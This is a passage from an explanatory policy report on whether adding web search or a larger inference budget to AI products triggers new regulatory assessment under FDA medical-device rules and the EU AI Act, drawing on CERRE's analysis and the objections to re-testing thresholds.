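| EU high-risk hiring system | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | The same test applies |
| EU general-purpose assistant | No high-risk assessment if its intended purpose stays outside the high-risk uses | The same answer |

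The medical device may need FDA review after an update even if the model's weights are unchanged, because the FDA's threshold concerns safety and effectiveness. If the device summarises patient records, web search could add useful evidence or introduce errors from an unreliable page. Web search would also be difficult to cover in a plan, because the manufacturer can't test every page that might appear. A search tool restricted to a fixed set of medical guidelines would be easier to describe and test.

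The larger budget is a more limited change. A plan could specify the new token limit, the lowest acceptable accuracy and the longest acceptable delay. The FDA's examples of performance improvements involve retraining, so the manufacturer would be wise to ask the agency whether this change belongs in a plan. If the plan does not cover the change, the manufacturer has to decide whether it is significant enough to require an application.

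In the hiring system, a search tool could bring in personal information about applicants that the original tests didn't include. It could also make the system less fair to people with little online presence or a common name. CERRE lists external tools and new data sources among the changes that can alter a system's risks, so an unplanned search tool would probably need a new assessment.

CERRE's examples, which are not meant to be complete, do not include a larger inference budget. There are two reasons to add it. Extra tokens could change which applicants reach the shortlist even if the system had the same information about them, and a larger budget can make a system more capable, as it did in AISI's hacking tests.

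The general-purpose assistant could gain as much capability as the other two products without needing a high-risk assessment. The Commission's test for companies that modify a general-purpose model probably wouldn't apply either, because the new abilities come from the software around the model. The model's original provider still has duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Search is a harder case if the assistant can also plan and act by itself. CERRE gives the example of an agent connected to a company's internal systems that carries out part of a high-risk task even though no one assigned it that purpose. The rule on changes of purpose assumes that a person or company decided how to use the system, so it is unclear who would be responsible.

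A company's own testing policy can cover changes that these legal thresholds miss. For example, Anthropic has promised to run evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. This promise applies even when the weights stay the same, but it would not by itself require a new test when only the inference budget changes.

### Objections to the rules

Developers worry that a low threshold for re-testing would make ordinary improvements too expensive. They often release updates in quick succession, and some fix safety problems. CERRE warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage such improvements. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, gave support or input for its analysis, though CERRE says the views are the author's own.

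Companies that sell access to a model through an API have a further objection, because they may have thousands of customers and little idea how each one uses the model. CERRE says monitoring every use for possible modifications may be impossible.

A high threshold, by contrast, could let a company avoid new assessments by making many small changes. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. This check would resemble the FDA's comparison with the original device, but it would add costs for companies whose updates had caused no problem.

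Approval in advance also depends on evidence that a change stayed within its declared limits. Usama and Qadir knew of no earlier method that could provide this evidence for language model updates, and their own method does not yet work for open-ended chat. A regulator that approved a planned chatbot update would therefore have no such evidence that the update had left the rest of the chatbot's behaviour unchanged.
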